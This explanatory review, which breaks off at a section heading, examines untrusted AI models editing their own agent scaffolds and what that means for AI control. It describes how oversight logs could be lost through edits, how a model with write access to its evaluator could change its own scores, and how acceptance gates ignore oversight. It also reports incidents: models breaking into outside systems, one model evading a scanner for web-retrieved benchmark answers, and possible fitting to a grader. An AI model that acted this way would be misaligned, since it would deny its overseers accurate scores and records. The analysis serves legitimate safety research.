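# When an untrusted AI model improves its own scaffold inside an AI company

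## What is a scaffold, and what changes when a model writes its own?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, called its scaffold. The model takes in text and returns text; by itself it cannot open a file, run a program or keep anything from one session to the next. Developers therefore give it written instructions, tools it can call, a place to store notes, and a loop that carries out each action and feeds the result back as the next input. Many papers call the scaffold a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses one word for both, because the loop keeps reassembling the instructions and tools while the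 agent runs. An evaluation harness is separate software that, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, hands out test tasks, records the attempts and grades them, and always tests a model and a scaffold together.

Engineers still write most scaffolds. But a scaffold is text and code, so a model that programs well can edit the one it runs under, and may become more capable without retraining. This matters especially in internal deployment, where an AI company uses its own model for work that can include building the next one. The company often does this before releasing the model, or without releasing it at all. The model may also be untrusted, meaning it is capable enough to do serious harm, and its developer cannot verify that its intentions are good and does not assume they are. A model can be untrusted without having done anything wrong.

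AI control is the study of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. It treats the model as possibly hostile because developers can't reliably tell whether a model that behaves well in tests means well or behaves well only while people are checking. If a safeguard would work against a hostile model, developers can rely on it without knowing which kind they have.

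### Capability parts and oversight parts

For example, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) starts from an agent written in a single 49-line Python file. The file contains a few sentences of instructions, one tool and a loop. The tool is bash, a command line through which the model can run almost any program. The loop calls the model, runs any commands in the reply, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. It ends when a reply contains no command.

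Suppose a company asks this agent to find out why one of its training scripts crashes. The model would list the files, read the script, run it, look at the error message and change a line. It could also get stuck quickly, because the 49-line scaffold can't limit the length of a command's output, stop a command that runs too long, shorten a long history or recover from an error. A single command that never finishes might end the job. The same model would finish more tasks if the scaffold had any of these missing features, kept notes between sessions or had a rule for retrying failed commands. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol edited this scaffold over five rounds, the file grew to 430 lines and gained code to truncate long outputs, compact the history and independently review finished work.

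Oversight is the logging, monitoring, permissions, review and shutdown powers that people use to check and restrain an agent. The 49-line file has almost none of it (in Xu's experiments, a separate program records the runs). Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), has the kinds of controls the company would want to add. Ark copies the user's project into a temporary folder and works only on that copy. Its file tools reject any path outside the folder. The model can start the tests but cannot choose the command that runs them, and the user has to approve its changes. Commercial agents have more extensive controls of the same kind. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists sandboxing and permission settings in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, along with hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in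 the agent's work and, in some products, can block an action.

Some of these restraints look alike but can fail independently. A sandbox sets technical limits on what a process can reach, while a permission rule determines which actions within those limits need a person's approval. Gertler and colleagues point out that an agent in an intact sandbox can still make an unauthorised deletion in its own workspace. An instruction not to delete anything is weaker than either restraint, because it is only text for the model to read and nothing enforces it.

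| Part of the coding agent | Effect on capability | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and notes | Carry findings from one session to the next | Little directly |
| Retry rules | Let the agent recover from a failed command | Little directly |
| Tools | Set which actions the agent can take | Set what it can touch and which actions pass through a check |
| History compaction | Keeps a long job within the amount of text the model can take in | Can drop details that a reviewer would want |
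| Permissions and sandbox | Narrow what the agent can use | Block actions or hold them for approval |
| Stop conditions | Determine whether the agent quits early or finishes | Limit how long it acts without a person |
| Logs | Hold the failures that an editor of the scaffold studies | Give reviewers their record of events |

Gertler and colleagues sort scaffolds into eight components in three bands: what the agent can do, what it may do, and what checks and sustains its work. The sorting is useful, but much of the table fits more than one band, and they themselves describe tool use as both a capability and a control. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, reports that in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a rule that denies all use of a tool also hides the tool from the model. That one setting both restrains the agent and makes it less able. Storage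 has a similar double role. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compares five coding agents, describes one storage layer that serves both the conversation history and the audit logs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) places both the summarising of long outputs and the saving of traces just after a tool has run. Someone who rewrites that code to save space may unintentionally alter the record that reviewers later depend on.

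An edit's effect is therefore hard to infer from the file it changes. Changing what the agent retrieves changes what the model sees, changing a test changes how people or programs judge the model's work, and widening a permission changes what the model can do and where. Gertler and colleagues warn that calling every edit "self-improvement" hides these differences.

### Who edits, and who controls the score

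*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) classifies self-improving systems by who proposes an edit, which code the edit may change, and where the evaluator sits. The evaluator is the tests and scoring code that decide whether an edit helped. Together with the older practice of editing by hand, these distinctions give four arrangements, and the developer decides less in each than in the one before.

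**People edit the scaffold.** Anthropic first improved Claude Code using feedback from its employees and outside users. It later added tests, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for habits such as over-engineering. In this arrangement, the developer decides what to change, which tests to run and when to release the result.

**A different model edits it.** In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the scaffold around gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, after reading full records of its runs. The developer still chooses the tasks, the scoring code and the proposer (the model that suggests edits). It could choose a proposer that it trusts more than the model doing the work, but current research doesn't suggest that it will. In Meta-Harness, which *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses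 as its example of outside editing, the editor is the stronger of the two agents, and a stronger model is not usually easier to trust.

**The same model edits the scaffold under a fixed evaluator.** This is the central case for an untrusted model. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model that solves the tasks also proposes edits to the scaffold, while running under the current version. The developer chooses the tasks, the parts that can be edited, and the gate, which is a check that a new version must pass before use. In this system, the gate accepts an edit only if the pass rate rises on at least one of two sets of tasks and doesn't fall on the other.

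Xu gives the model far more freedom, letting it change any part of any file except the outer interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. The requirements for accepting an edit are also looser. The edit must touch only the scaffold, change something besides the model's notes, stay within a limit on new lines and complete a trial run with a stand-in for the model. It does not have to improve the score, and the scaffold that GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, produced for itself ended up scoring below the original 49-line scaffold. Both systems have a fixed evaluator, but only the first system's evaluator can reject an edit.

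**The same model can also edit the evaluator or the gate.** Shah and Kathrotia advise developers to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, and they list keeping those files in folders the agent can write to as a recurring failure. A company could therefore give a model this access by accident, through a careless file permission. The company would still decide what work to assign, whether to adopt the result and when to shut the agent down, but it would base those decisions on scores that the model could change.

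Hyperagents, a system that Hebbar and colleagues discuss, allows the rules by which one agent improves another to be edited. This is not necessarily an example of this last arrangement, because a model can rewrite its method of proposing changes without being able to change the tests. The developer's scores would then still be informative.

### What an edit can add

A scaffold edit changes text and code, so it can take effect the next time the agent runs, and people can read it line by line and restore the old version. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, learned in training. Changing the weights takes a training run, and nobody can review the result by reading the numbers.

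Many scaffold gains come from elicitation, which means drawing out what a fixed model can already do through prompting, tools, more computation or light fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is not a scaffold edit. Shah and Kathrotia describe how to recognise gains of this kind. If the model works out the right repair to the training script in its written reasoning, but the editing tool rejects the format of its patch, the scaffold is at fault, and fixing the tool lets the model use an ability it already had. If every command runs without errors and the relevant information stays in the model's context, but every attempt still fails, the limit is probably the model itself.

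Extra computation can make elicitation expensive. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model was given the same prompt under two setups. The run with a single agent took 20 minutes, cost $9 and produced a broken computer game. The run with a fuller scaffold and several agents produced a working game, but took 6 hours and cost $200.

A search tool does something different, because it brings in information that the weights may not contain. The clearest example of a new resource comes from Hebbar and colleagues, who tested their system on matching Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges. Scaffold edits alone raised accuracy by 36.5 percentage points, to 50.0%, and training the weights then raised it to 70.1%. By their own account, the edited scaffold relied on a conventional text classifier, a small statistical program that learns categories from labelled examples.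 They conclude that scaffold edits shape how a model searches and acts, while weight updates build an intuition for the domain that no scaffold can instil. That distinction looks too neat, because the classifier gave the agent a way to learn the subject from data before any of the model's weights had changed.

The distinction matters for safety testing because thorough testing of the old agent might have revealed an ability that a later edit only draws out, but could not have revealed what the agent can do with a resource it did not yet have.

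### The sharp left turn

One worry is that an AI system's capability may jump while its alignment (the match between what it aims at and what its developers want) does not keep up. Soares (2022) gave a well-known general version of this worry in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, including some that allow them to reshape the world, and that their alignment will fail to generalise along with their capabilities. He called this the sharp left turn. In a follow-up post, he added that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system had before. He says in the original passage that he is summarising his view instead of arguing for it.

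Others expect alignment to generalise farther than capability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review by Steven Byrnes, presents their argument that an AI with a robust motivation to be obedient can act on it in many different situations, including new ones. Pessimists question whether the AI has that robust motivation in the first place. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, and he attributes part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much the AI works on its own and how much people supervise it.

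A gain from a better scaffold partly resembles the leap that Soares has in mind, because the agent becomes more capable while the safeguards people chose for the old version stay the same. But the gain is smaller and easier to observe, since the weights do not change and developers can run the old and new versions on the same tasks. When Xu did this with tasks held back from the editing process, the scaffolds that GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had made for themselves scored about 5 percentage points higher than the 49-line original, a far smaller gain than the leap Soares describes.

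A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Gertler and colleagues relay a preliminary result that OpenAI obtained after its models broke into outside systems during tests in July 2026. The models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under a production scaffold and its instructions, compared with the research set-up. This is OpenAI's own figure and applies to one evaluation, but it suggests that a scaffold can affect how safely a model acts as well as how much it can do.

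The other complication is that a comparison covers only the tasks someone thought to run. Xu also tested the GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold on five benchmarks that had played no part in the editing, and it averaged about 12.5 points above the original. Most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, and scores on the other four changed little. The gain on BrowseComp-Plus must therefore have been several tens of points, yet the tasks used to improve the scaffold had given no sign of it.

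## How does a model improve its own scaffold?

A model improves its own scaffold by trial and error. The agent attempts a set of tasks, the proposer studies the failed attempts and edits the scaffold, and a program decides whether the new version replaces the old one. This improvement loop can run many times without anyone retraining the model. Published designs differ mainly in how much of the scaffold the proposer can change and what a new version must achieve before it is used.

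In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues had a model edit its own scaffold under a fixed evaluator. The loop is fairly cautious because the model can change only certain parts of the scaffold and every edit is tested.

### One round of Self-Harness

Zhang and colleagues write *M* for the model, *h* for the scaffold and *E* for the evaluator. *M* and *E* stay fixed while the system produces a series of scaffolds, *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. Before the first round, the researchers divide the tasks into a held-in set and a held-out set. The proposer learns about failures on the held-in tasks but never sees the held-out ones.

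In each round, the model first attempts every task in both sets using the current scaffold. For each held-in task, the system stores the trace (the messages, tool calls and test results), the final output and the evaluator's verdict.

The system then groups the failed runs by cause. It labels each run with what the evaluator finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to that, and the general habit behind the behaviour. Runs go into the same group only if all three parts of the label match. For example, two runs might both time out, one because the agent kept repeating a failed command and the other because it kept reading files and never started writing. They belong in different groups because they need different repairs.

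Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the agent does this sorting, but in their method section they write that the evaluation system does it. The difference would matter with an untrusted model, because the labels influence which failures the loop tries to fix.

Next, the same model acts as proposer, still running under the current scaffold. It receives the groups of failures, a list of the parts it may edit, examples of behaviour worth preserving and summaries of edits it has already tried. It returns several edits, which must differ in substance and should each change as little as possible. Every edit has an audit record that lists the failure it targets, the part it changes, the expected effect and what might get worse. This record helps a reviewer follow the model's reasoning, but if the model is untrusted, the record is only a claim. The system's own records of which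 parts changed, the scores and the decision are better evidence.

Finally, the system applies each edit separately to the current scaffold, runs every resulting version on both sets of tasks, and merges the edits that pass the gate into the next scaffold.

### The acceptance rule

The gate counts passed attempts. Write Δin for the change in passes on the held-in set and Δout for the change on the held-out set. The rule that neither count may fall and at least one must rise then becomes

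Δin ≥ 0, Δout ≥ 0, and max(Δin, Δout) > 0.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of jobs that an agent carries out through a command line, shows the scale involved. Zhang and colleagues used 64 of its tasks, with two attempts at each. Their published pass rates fit a division into 43 held-in and 21 held-out tasks, which gives 86 and 42 attempts. MiniMax M2.5, one of their three models, started with 37 passes on the held-in set and 17 on the held-out set. Suppose it then proposed these three edits, which are invented for illustration:

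| Invented edit | Held-in passes | Held-out passes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a first draft of the required file at once | 41 (+4) | 17 (0) | Accept |
| Install every missing software package before starting | 46 (+9) | 15 (−2) | Reject |
| Stop as soon as the required file exists | 38 (+1) | 19 (+2) | Accept |

The package edit adds seven passes overall, more than either of the others, but the gate rejects it because the held-out count falls. The held-in tasks are the ones whose failures prompted the edit, so a gain on them and a loss on the held-out tasks may mean the edit suits only the held-in tasks.

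Luck can also get an edit accepted, because one extra pass among 128 attempts is enough. If every attempt succeeded independently at the starting pass rates, the gate would accept an edit with no effect about 28% of the time. Running each task more often would help the gate catch harmful edits, but it would lower that figure only to about 25%, however many runs were added. Requiring a minimum rise in passes would lower it more. By the end, the held-out set is also weaker evidence than unused tasks would be, because the gate has used it to judge every edit.

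### Merging without a test

In the example, the gate accepts the early draft and the early stop. The algorithm then merges them and adopts the result without testing it. Skipping this test would make no difference if the gate had accepted only one edit, because the merged scaffold would be the version the gate had just tested. With two edits, it can matter a lot. The early stop worked on the old scaffold because the agent wrote the required file at the end of its work. On the merged scaffold, the agent writes a rough draft of that file at the start and then stops because the file exists. Zhang and colleagues write of merging "compatible" edits, but they describe no check for compatibility.

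The next round begins by scoring the merged scaffold, so the damage would show up there, but the algorithm uses that score only as the new baseline. It doesn't compare the score with the one from before the merge, and it has no step that restores the earlier scaffold. If the passes had dropped to 10 and 5, a later edit that brought them to 12 and 5 would count as an improvement. After the last round, the algorithm returns the merged scaffold without scoring it.

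Fixing this would take only one extra evaluation, after the last round. In earlier rounds, the next round already scores the merged scaffold, so the gate could apply its usual rule to that score and go back to the old version if either count had fallen. The experiments give no sign that a bad merge survived to the end. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and all nine final scaffolds scored higher than the originals on both sets. However, the loop itself does not guarantee this result.

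### What the models changed

Most of the edits that survived were short pieces of advice. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, MiniMax M2.5 kept three edits. It added an instruction to identify the required output file and create a first version as early as possible. It corrected the label it used when passing images to tools. It also switched on a loop breaker. After 50 tool messages, the scaffold inserts a note that the agent appears to be stuck and should take the smallest remaining step towards finishing.

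Qwen3.5-35B-A3B kept four edits to its scaffold. Three were rules that the agent should check for missing Python modules before starting, take no more than three exploratory steps in a row without changing something, and never repeat a failed command unchanged. The fourth was code that responds to tool errors by reminding the agent to create whatever file is missing. In one task under the original scaffold, the model wrote the script it was asked for, failed several times to edit it, and then deleted it before stopping. Under the new scaffold, it recreated the script, repaired it and left it in place.

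The other benchmarks led to different edits. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real Python projects, all three models strengthened their checks before submitting work. MiniMax M2.5 added a helper agent that looks for empty submissions. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the models learned to read every page of results before acting. MiniMax M2.5 had first asked all seven guests at a dinner to pay their share because it had not read far enough through the transactions. With the edited scaffold, it found that four had already paid, and it sent requests only to the other three.

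A reviewer should read these edits even though they look harmless, and reading any one of them would take only a minute. For example, one of GLM-5's edits tells the agent to make newly installed tools and settings persist across sessions, such as by adding programs to system folders or editing start-up files. That makes sense in a test environment that the researchers discard after each task, but on a company's shared machine it would lead the agent to make lasting changes outside its own workspace. The gate could not account for this because it counts only passes. Zhang and colleagues accept that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate.

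### When each edit also changes the editor

The proposer in Self-Harness runs under the current scaffold, but it does not edit the files itself. Xu, who looked at the public code, reports that the model receives text and returns a structured plan, which a separate program applies. A better file editor or retry rule would therefore do little to improve its next proposal. Other designs let the agent edit its scaffold with the same tools it is improving, so changes that help it with tasks can also make it better at editing.

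The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for realistic systems, and according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version became possible only with powerful language-model agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the Self-Harness researchers, drops the proof requirement and tests each change on programming problems instead.

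Their system starts with one coding agent, which has a command line and a simple file editor, and keeps an archive of its working descendants. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from the archive, favoring high-scoring agents with few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task on its own code. The system tests the resulting child agent on 10 problems and, if the child can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, it then tests the strongest children on 200 problems.

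A child agent doesn't have to score higher than its parent to enter the archive. It only has to run and still be able to edit code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that a weak version may contain something a later version can build on, and the lineage of their best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score. They also ran the system without an archive, so that each agent had to build on the latest one. This setup did worse because one poor edit made later improvements harder.

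Another comparison tested whether self-editing matters by having the original agent do all the editing, however good its descendants became. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that a better agent is also a better editor, at least when the tasks involve programming. The evidence would be stronger with many repeated runs, but a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

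The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only part of itself. The models' weights stay frozen, and the agents cannot alter the archive or the way the system picks parents. The model that writes the edits can also differ from the one that does the tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the problems.

Later systems let the model change more of the process. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's search through many versions, but combines the agent that does tasks and the agent that makes edits into one program, all of which can be edited. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while it works on a task. That seems to leave no pause for a gate to test each new version before the agent starts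 using it.

### Freedom without a score test

Xu's system produces a single sequence of versions and keeps no archive. In each of the five main rounds, the agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The same agent then starts a fresh session to improve the scaffold it is running on. It can read the complete records of all 60 attempts, the record of its previous editing session and its own notes. The maximum number of lines it can add falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth, because in early trials without a limit the model collected rules that suited only individual tasks.

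A self-editing agent can also break the tools it needs to repair itself. If an editing session fails, the outer program first uses the current scaffold to try to fix the problem. If that doesn't work, it uses the scaffold from one round earlier. Xu's main experiments needed only one repair, after GLM-5.3-Flash wrote a test script that ran forever and used up the session. The model fixed the problem by adding a time limit on commands.

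Xu defends giving the model so much freedom by arguing that fixed components and hand-built analysis steps mostly make up for the weaknesses of current models, and may become unnecessary as models improve. But his results show that without a score test, a current model can make its scaffold worse. GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deleted old parts of the conversation when the conversation grew too long. This removed information that the agent needed, so its runs became longer. Luna mistook the long runs for useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over several rounds. In conversations with a user, the agent lost the user's requests and kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out.

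A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a smaller mistake of the same kind in a later stage of the experiment. It read a record in which an agent had sent the user a question, received no answer and then placed an order that it could not undo. Sol added a rule that ended the task after any such message. In one category of tasks, the agent had to keep working after sending a message, and the number solved fell from 8 out of 20 to none. Sol had rerun some old tasks before making the edit, but none from that category.

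A gate like the one in Self-Harness would probably have rejected both changes if its test sets included the affected tasks. Xu agrees that the lack of validation is a weakness, but says that validating each update in his framework would take too many resources. The gate in Self-Harness requires running every proposed edit on every task twice.

### An outside editor

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent, the proposer, to improve the scaffold of another. The proposer is Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. The other agent's model stays frozen; in the text-classification experiments, it was gpt-oss-120b. The proposer's own scaffold also stays the same.

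The proposer can read the code, scores and traces of every earlier version, which are stored in folders. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. It can build on any earlier version, and a typical run tests about 60 versions over 20 rounds. At the end, the researchers keep the versions with the best trade-offs, for example between accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read, and score them on a separate test set. No decision during the search depends on that set, so it is a cleaner final test than the held-out tasks in Self-Harness.

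Access to the traces made a large difference. In the text-classification experiments, the median version was 34.6% accurate when the proposer could see only earlier code and scores. Model-written summaries raised this to 34.9%, and the full traces raised it to 50.0%. Lee and colleagues explain that a scaffold's early decision about what to store or show can cause a failure many steps later, and a summary often leaves out the connection. Self-Harness improved its scaffolds using grouped summaries of failures, so full traces aren't always necessary. However, the two systems faced different tasks, and nobody has compared them directly.

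An outside editor can be the same model as the one whose scaffold it edits. Xu notes that Meta-Harness also improved a scaffold for Opus 4.6, the model its proposer uses. Opus 4.6 did both the editing and the work, under two different scaffolds.

### What each design keeps fixed

| Design | What the proposer can change | What stays fixed | Condition for keeping a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Chosen settings in one file | Weights, evaluator, task sets and the loop | Passes fall on neither set and rise on at least one |
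| Darwin Gödel Machine | All of the agent's own code | Weights, benchmarks, archive and choice of parents | It runs and can still edit code |
| Xu's system | All scaffold code and notes | Weights, outer interface, graders, checks and sandboxes | It runs and stays within the line limit |
| Meta-Harness | Another agent's scaffold, in one file | Both models' weights, the proposer's scaffold and the final test | It fits the required interface; the best trade-offs survive to the end |

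*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) keeps fewer parts fixed than any design in the table. It trains the model's weights, lets the model edit the scaffold while solving tasks, and studies repairs to the evaluation harness. These repairs can be useful because faulty tests are a problem, but they also let the model influence its own score. The developer would therefore need a separate set of tests that the model cannot edit.

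None of the conditions in the table measures oversight. Suppose an edit removed a log for human reviewers from the editable part of a scaffold, without affecting the agent's work. Self-Harness would reject the edit if the pass counts stayed the same, but only because it rejects every edit that brings no gain. If the edit also contained a useful change, or if chance produced an extra pass, the missing log would not count against it. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Xu's system don't require a gain, so they could keep the edit even if all it did was remove the log. Xu's limit on new lines would not stop this, because it ignores deletions.

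Xu guards against this with his fixed outer interface, which records the runs. The original scaffold also contains an instruction not to cheat, but the model could delete it, so the outer program adds another copy to every task description.

Even without such measures, a log that the proposer reads has some protection, because the results with full traces suggest that losing it would make later improvements harder to find. This doesn't apply to a log that only people read, since losing it affects neither the score nor the next round of edits.

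## How much capability does a model gain from a better scaffold?

Published gains from scaffold edits range from nothing to about 40 percentage points. The largest gains come from experiments that began with an almost bare scaffold that lacked something important for the tasks, such as web search. Engineers at an AI company would normally have added such things already. Only a few experiments directly address how much a strong model could improve a scaffold that already has them, which is the question that matters for internal deployment.

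### Nine models edit the same scaffold

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models each try to improve the scaffold of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That scaffold started as a simple loop with a command line and a way to submit an answer. Each editing model worked under a separate, fixed scaffold modelled on Claude Code. It could read full records of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attempts at 160 visible tasks, change any part of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scaffold, and request up to 20 scored evaluations within 48 hours. The researchers then froze the edited scaffold and scored it on 448 tasks the editor had not seen.

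The tasks fall into three domains. The search domain covers hard research questions and expert-level exam questions, the office domain covers professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, and the general domain covers assorted agent jobs such as handling email. Search and office each count for 40% of the overall score, and general for 20%.

| Who edited the scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall | Gain |
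|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting scaffold) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 11.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 | 9.4 |
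| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 6.2 |
| People (one scaffold per domain) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 17.8 |

Every editor raised the overall score, and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.2 points of the human-built scaffolds. But about 13 of the 16.6 points it gained came from search. The starting scaffold had no search tool, so GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one, along with a web page fetcher and a cleaner that strips out scripts and styling, all of which a mature scaffold would have.

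Scores on office tasks barely changed. The best editor added 3.3 points, and two editors lowered the score slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that these tasks need specialised ways of working that are hard to discover. On general tasks, the scaffolds edited by GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max both beat the human-built one, which Huang and colleagues call a milestone. However, that domain has only 64 tasks, so the gap between 59.4% and 56.3% is two tasks, 38 solved against 36.

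A difference of two tasks could easily be luck, especially since the researchers ran every experiment only once. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B submitted identical code for evaluation three times, and the scores on the visible tasks varied by 2.2 points. The order of neighbouring models in the table therefore means little, and so does the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the human-built scaffolds. Noise of that size could not explain the 10-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B, although a second run by either editor might have gone differently.

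The choice of tasks also makes the gains larger than they would be on ordinary work. Huang and colleagues tried 2,329 candidate tasks under 12 different scaffolds. They removed almost all the tasks on which better scaffolds did not score higher, and favoured those where scores tracked scaffold quality most closely. This is reasonable for a test of editing skill, but it makes 16.6 points too high an estimate for tasks in general. Four models wrote the 12 scaffolds, and the researchers later tested three of those models, which took the top three places. They may be the best editors, but the selection could also have favoured tasks that suit the kind of scaffold they write.

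### When the editor and the worker are the same model

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues had GLM-5.2 edit a scaffold that it then used itself, which no model did in their main experiment. Its score rose from 38.0 to 48.4, with gains in all three domains. But while editing, GLM-5.2 worked under a separate scaffold that stayed fixed, so its edits could not make it a better editor.

Qwen3.7-Max also edited a scaffold for GLM-5.2, with a worse result. The overall score rose by 4.7 points because the search score rose by 20, but the general score fell from 73.4 to 46.9 (from 47 solved tasks to 30). A company that looked only at the overall score would have adopted this scaffold.

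A third model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, started at 13.9 and reached 27.9 with one editor and 29.2 with the other. Huang and colleagues present these results as evidence that scaffolds transfer between models, but the editors started again for each model. The experiment therefore shows that the editing process works for several models, not that a finished scaffold can be moved from one to another.

### What a run costs, and when the gains stop

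GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each cost less than $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points for less than a dollar. These figures cover only the editing model. A full run of 20 evaluations also requires about 4,480 attempts at the visible tasks, because each general task needs three attempts. Another model also grades many of the answers. Even so, these costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a company, or an agent with a modest computing budget, could afford to try this often.

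Larger budgets seemed to help. Huang and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max limits of 24, 36 and 48 hours, with 10, 15 and 20 evaluations respectively, and both models' final scores rose with each increase. But the evidence is weak for Qwen3.7-Max. In the main experiment it stopped after 15 evaluations and about 200 of its 1,000 permitted steps, which the middle budget would also have allowed, so its last improvement may be due more to chance than to extra work.

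Most editors found their best ideas early, and some then did damage. Huang and colleagues describe three runs in detail, using scores on the visible tasks:

- Qwen3.6-27B climbed from 33.0 to 49.7 by round 10. In round 15 it added a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and the score fell to 0.3. Repairs brought it back to 45.4, and the model stopped there without restoring the better version, having put most of the difference down to noise.
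- DeepSeek V4 Pro peaked at 46.5 in round 3. It spent the remaining rounds adjusting prompts and rules, dismissed its best score as an outlier and finished at 42.6.
- Kimi K2.7 Code reached 45.9 in round 13, tried seven more ideas without success, and went back to the round-13 version.

A simple rule that restored the best version might have saved several points in the first two runs. The final scores in the table therefore partly reflect how carefully each model tracked its own results, and better tracking could raise them without better ideas.

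The early peaks do not settle whether self-improvement can build on itself, because the editors' own scaffolds never changed, unlike those in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Huang and colleagues also corrected the scores of one editor, MiniMax M3. They scanned for benchmark answers retrieved from the web, found that M3 had tried to evade the scanner, and set the affected attempts to zero before calculating the results in the table.

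### The Self-Harness scores

In Self-Harness, the same model does the tasks and proposes the scaffold edits, so the results fit the central case better. Zhang and colleagues again started from a minimal scaffold, with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands. They ran each task twice.

| Benchmark (held-in / held-out tasks) | Model | All tasks, before and after | Held-out tasks, before and after |
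|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (43 / 21) | MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| | GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (67 / 33) | MiniMax M2.5 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.5 → 41.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld (90 / 90) | MiniMax M2.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
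| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 22.5 → 52.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 44.4 → 85.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The held-out gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the gate had already used those tasks and the sets are small. GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on SWE-bench is one extra pass in 66 attempts. Chance and selection could explain a gain that small, but probably not one of 20 points or more.

The largest gain, GLM-5's 40.6 points on AppWorld, came with two rules: the one about reading every page of results, and another about distinguishing tasks that require information from those that require only an action. In one payment task, the agent had given a written answer where the benchmark required none. Reading every page would help in many real jobs, but leaving the answer blank may help only with AppWorld's grader. Some of the gain may therefore reflect familiarity with the test.

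### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

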